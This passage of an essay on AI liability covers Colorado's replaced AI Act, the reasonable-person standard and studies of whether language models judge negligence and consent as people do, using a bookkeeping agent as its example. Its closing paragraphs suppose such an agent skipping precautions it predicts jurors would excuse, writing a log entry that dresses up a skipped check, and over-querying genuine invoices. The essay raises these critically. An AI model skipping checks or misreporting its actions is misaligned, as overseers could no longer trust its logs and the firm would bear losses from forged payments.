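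The duty of care never took effect. The governor called for changes almost as soon as the Act became law, and the legislature twice failed to agree on reforms before delaying the Act to 30 June 2026, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* recounts. In March 2026 a working group produced a replacement, which the legislature adopted almost unchanged and the governor signed on 14 May. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) confirms that the new law repeals the 2024 Act, including the duty of care.

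Colorado's new AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by x.AI could delay it. The law requires transparency and documentation and gives people rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about them. According to Holland & Knight (2026), it also stops companies from using contracts to pass on liability for their own discrimination through such tools. For example, a lender that discriminates with rented software couldn't make the supplier cover the cost of the lender's own acts.

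Shook, Hardy & Bacon count Colorado's duty of reasonable care among the "vague standards" that the legislature removed. Reasonable care is vague in ordinary negligence too. But like an engineer designing a car to drive carefully, a company trying to comply with Colorado's version would have had to work out in advance what care required of every high-risk system it used. The presumption was meant to help with that, but qualifying for it would have taken a lot of paperwork.

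The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law American judges often follow, is working on the problem more slowly. In 2024 it began a project on civil liability for AI, led by Mark Geistfeld of New York University. Courts have decided too few cases for the institute to restate the existing law, so it will write a set of "Principles", which recommend what the law should be. The Principles won't be binding, but a judge who has to decide a case about a forged invoice without any precedent would probably find them useful.

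### Agents that apply the test themselves

Courts apply the reasonable-person test after something has gone wrong, but an AI agent could also apply it before acting. For example, it could hold off on paying an invoice that a careful person would query.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should be designed to refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for ask for them. This would mean giving agents legal duties directly, which O'Keefe and colleagues think is possible without making agents legal persons with rights of their own. Earlier writers had imagined translating a few laws into computer code, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current models can read laws in ordinary language and reason about them. They focus mainly on core parts of constitutional and criminal law, but much of accident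 law is little more than an instruction to be reasonable, and an agent has to know what reasonable people expect in order to follow it.

*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) suggested that language models might already have the building blocks for judging what is reasonable, but that only testing could show whether they do. Arbel's study tested this by repeating three experiments on human volunteers with language models in their place, collecting about 10,000 judgements. Arbel randomly varied the facts across thousands of separate sessions, each with no memory of the others, so a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. Asking a model to define negligence would only have tested its memory of textbooks. In about half of the sessions, Arbel also told the model to play a particular person, such as a 61-year-old homeowner with a high-school education, and the main results come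 from those sessions.

In the negligence experiment, someone fails to take a precaution and an accident follows. Versions of the story differ in whether 90% or 10% of people take that precaution and whether it is cheap or expensive. The human volunteers rated the person 4.98 points more negligent, on a 21-point scale, when the precaution was common. Its cost made a difference of only 1.1 points, which could have been due to chance. This is nearly the reverse of Hand's formula. On average, seven models' ratings also depended more on how common the precaution was than on its cost, but both effects were larger, at 9.71 and 4.41 points. Cost had the larger effect only for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

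If jurors reason like these volunteers, they may compare an AI agent with similar agents whatever the judge tells them. Once most firms let their agents pay new accounts without a phone call, jurors will find it harder to call the practice careless, however easy the call is to make.

The second experiment was about a customer who buys something only for the reward points. People thought a lie about the points mattered more to him than a lie about what the item was, yet they thought he had consented more when the lie was about the points. Seven of eight models reproduced this pattern. But the difference in consent ratings was 1.04 points on a seven-point scale for people and 0.35 for the models, whose ratings were much lower in both versions.

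The third experiment was about a seller who promised no fees but put a $2.99 fee in the contract's small print. All eight models agreed with ordinary people that a court would be quite likely to enforce the fee, that the customer had consented to it only moderately, and that it was unfair. Five of the eight answered more like ordinary people than like lawyers, though with so few models this could be chance.

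Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what tends to matter to people than how much it matters, and recommends using them somewhat as judges use dictionaries. That advice seems about right for a judge in *Leonard v. PepsiCo*. Patel and colleagues' results suggest more caution when one side is a company or the government. They compared their models with 500 people, about half of whom said what amount would be reasonable and the rest what would be ideal. The typical person thought a carmaker should reasonably spend 15% of its profits on extra safety features, while the typical model answer was 5%. The typical person thought the government could reasonably detain an immigrant for 10 days before removal, while the typical model answer was 90 days. The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people. The researchers told the models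 to answer without reasoning, so an agent that reasons first might do better.

Even perfect predictions wouldn't make the bookkeeping agent careful. In Arbel's experiments, the model reads a story that contains the important facts, then gives a verdict. The bookkeeping agent gets a PDF and has to notice for itself that the account number is new. A model that would condemn a clerk for ignoring a changed account number may ignore one itself.

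An agent might correctly predict that a careful person would phone the mill, but pay anyway because its instructions are to clear the queue by five o'clock. To comply, it has to act on the prediction even if it misses the deadline. It also needs a threshold for querying invoices. The exaggerated effects in Arbel's results matter here because an agent that overreacts to anything unusual would query hundreds of genuine invoices, and the firm's staff would soon start approving them without looking.

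Being careful is also different from doing what people will excuse. An agent that was very good at predicting jurors could use that skill to work out which precautions it can skip, or to write a log entry that makes a skipped phone call sound sensible. And if jurors forgive whatever is common, an agent relying on such predictions would have advised the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* that they didn't need radios. The bookkeeping firm will learn more about its agent by sending it forged invoices than by asking it what a reasonable clerk would do with one.
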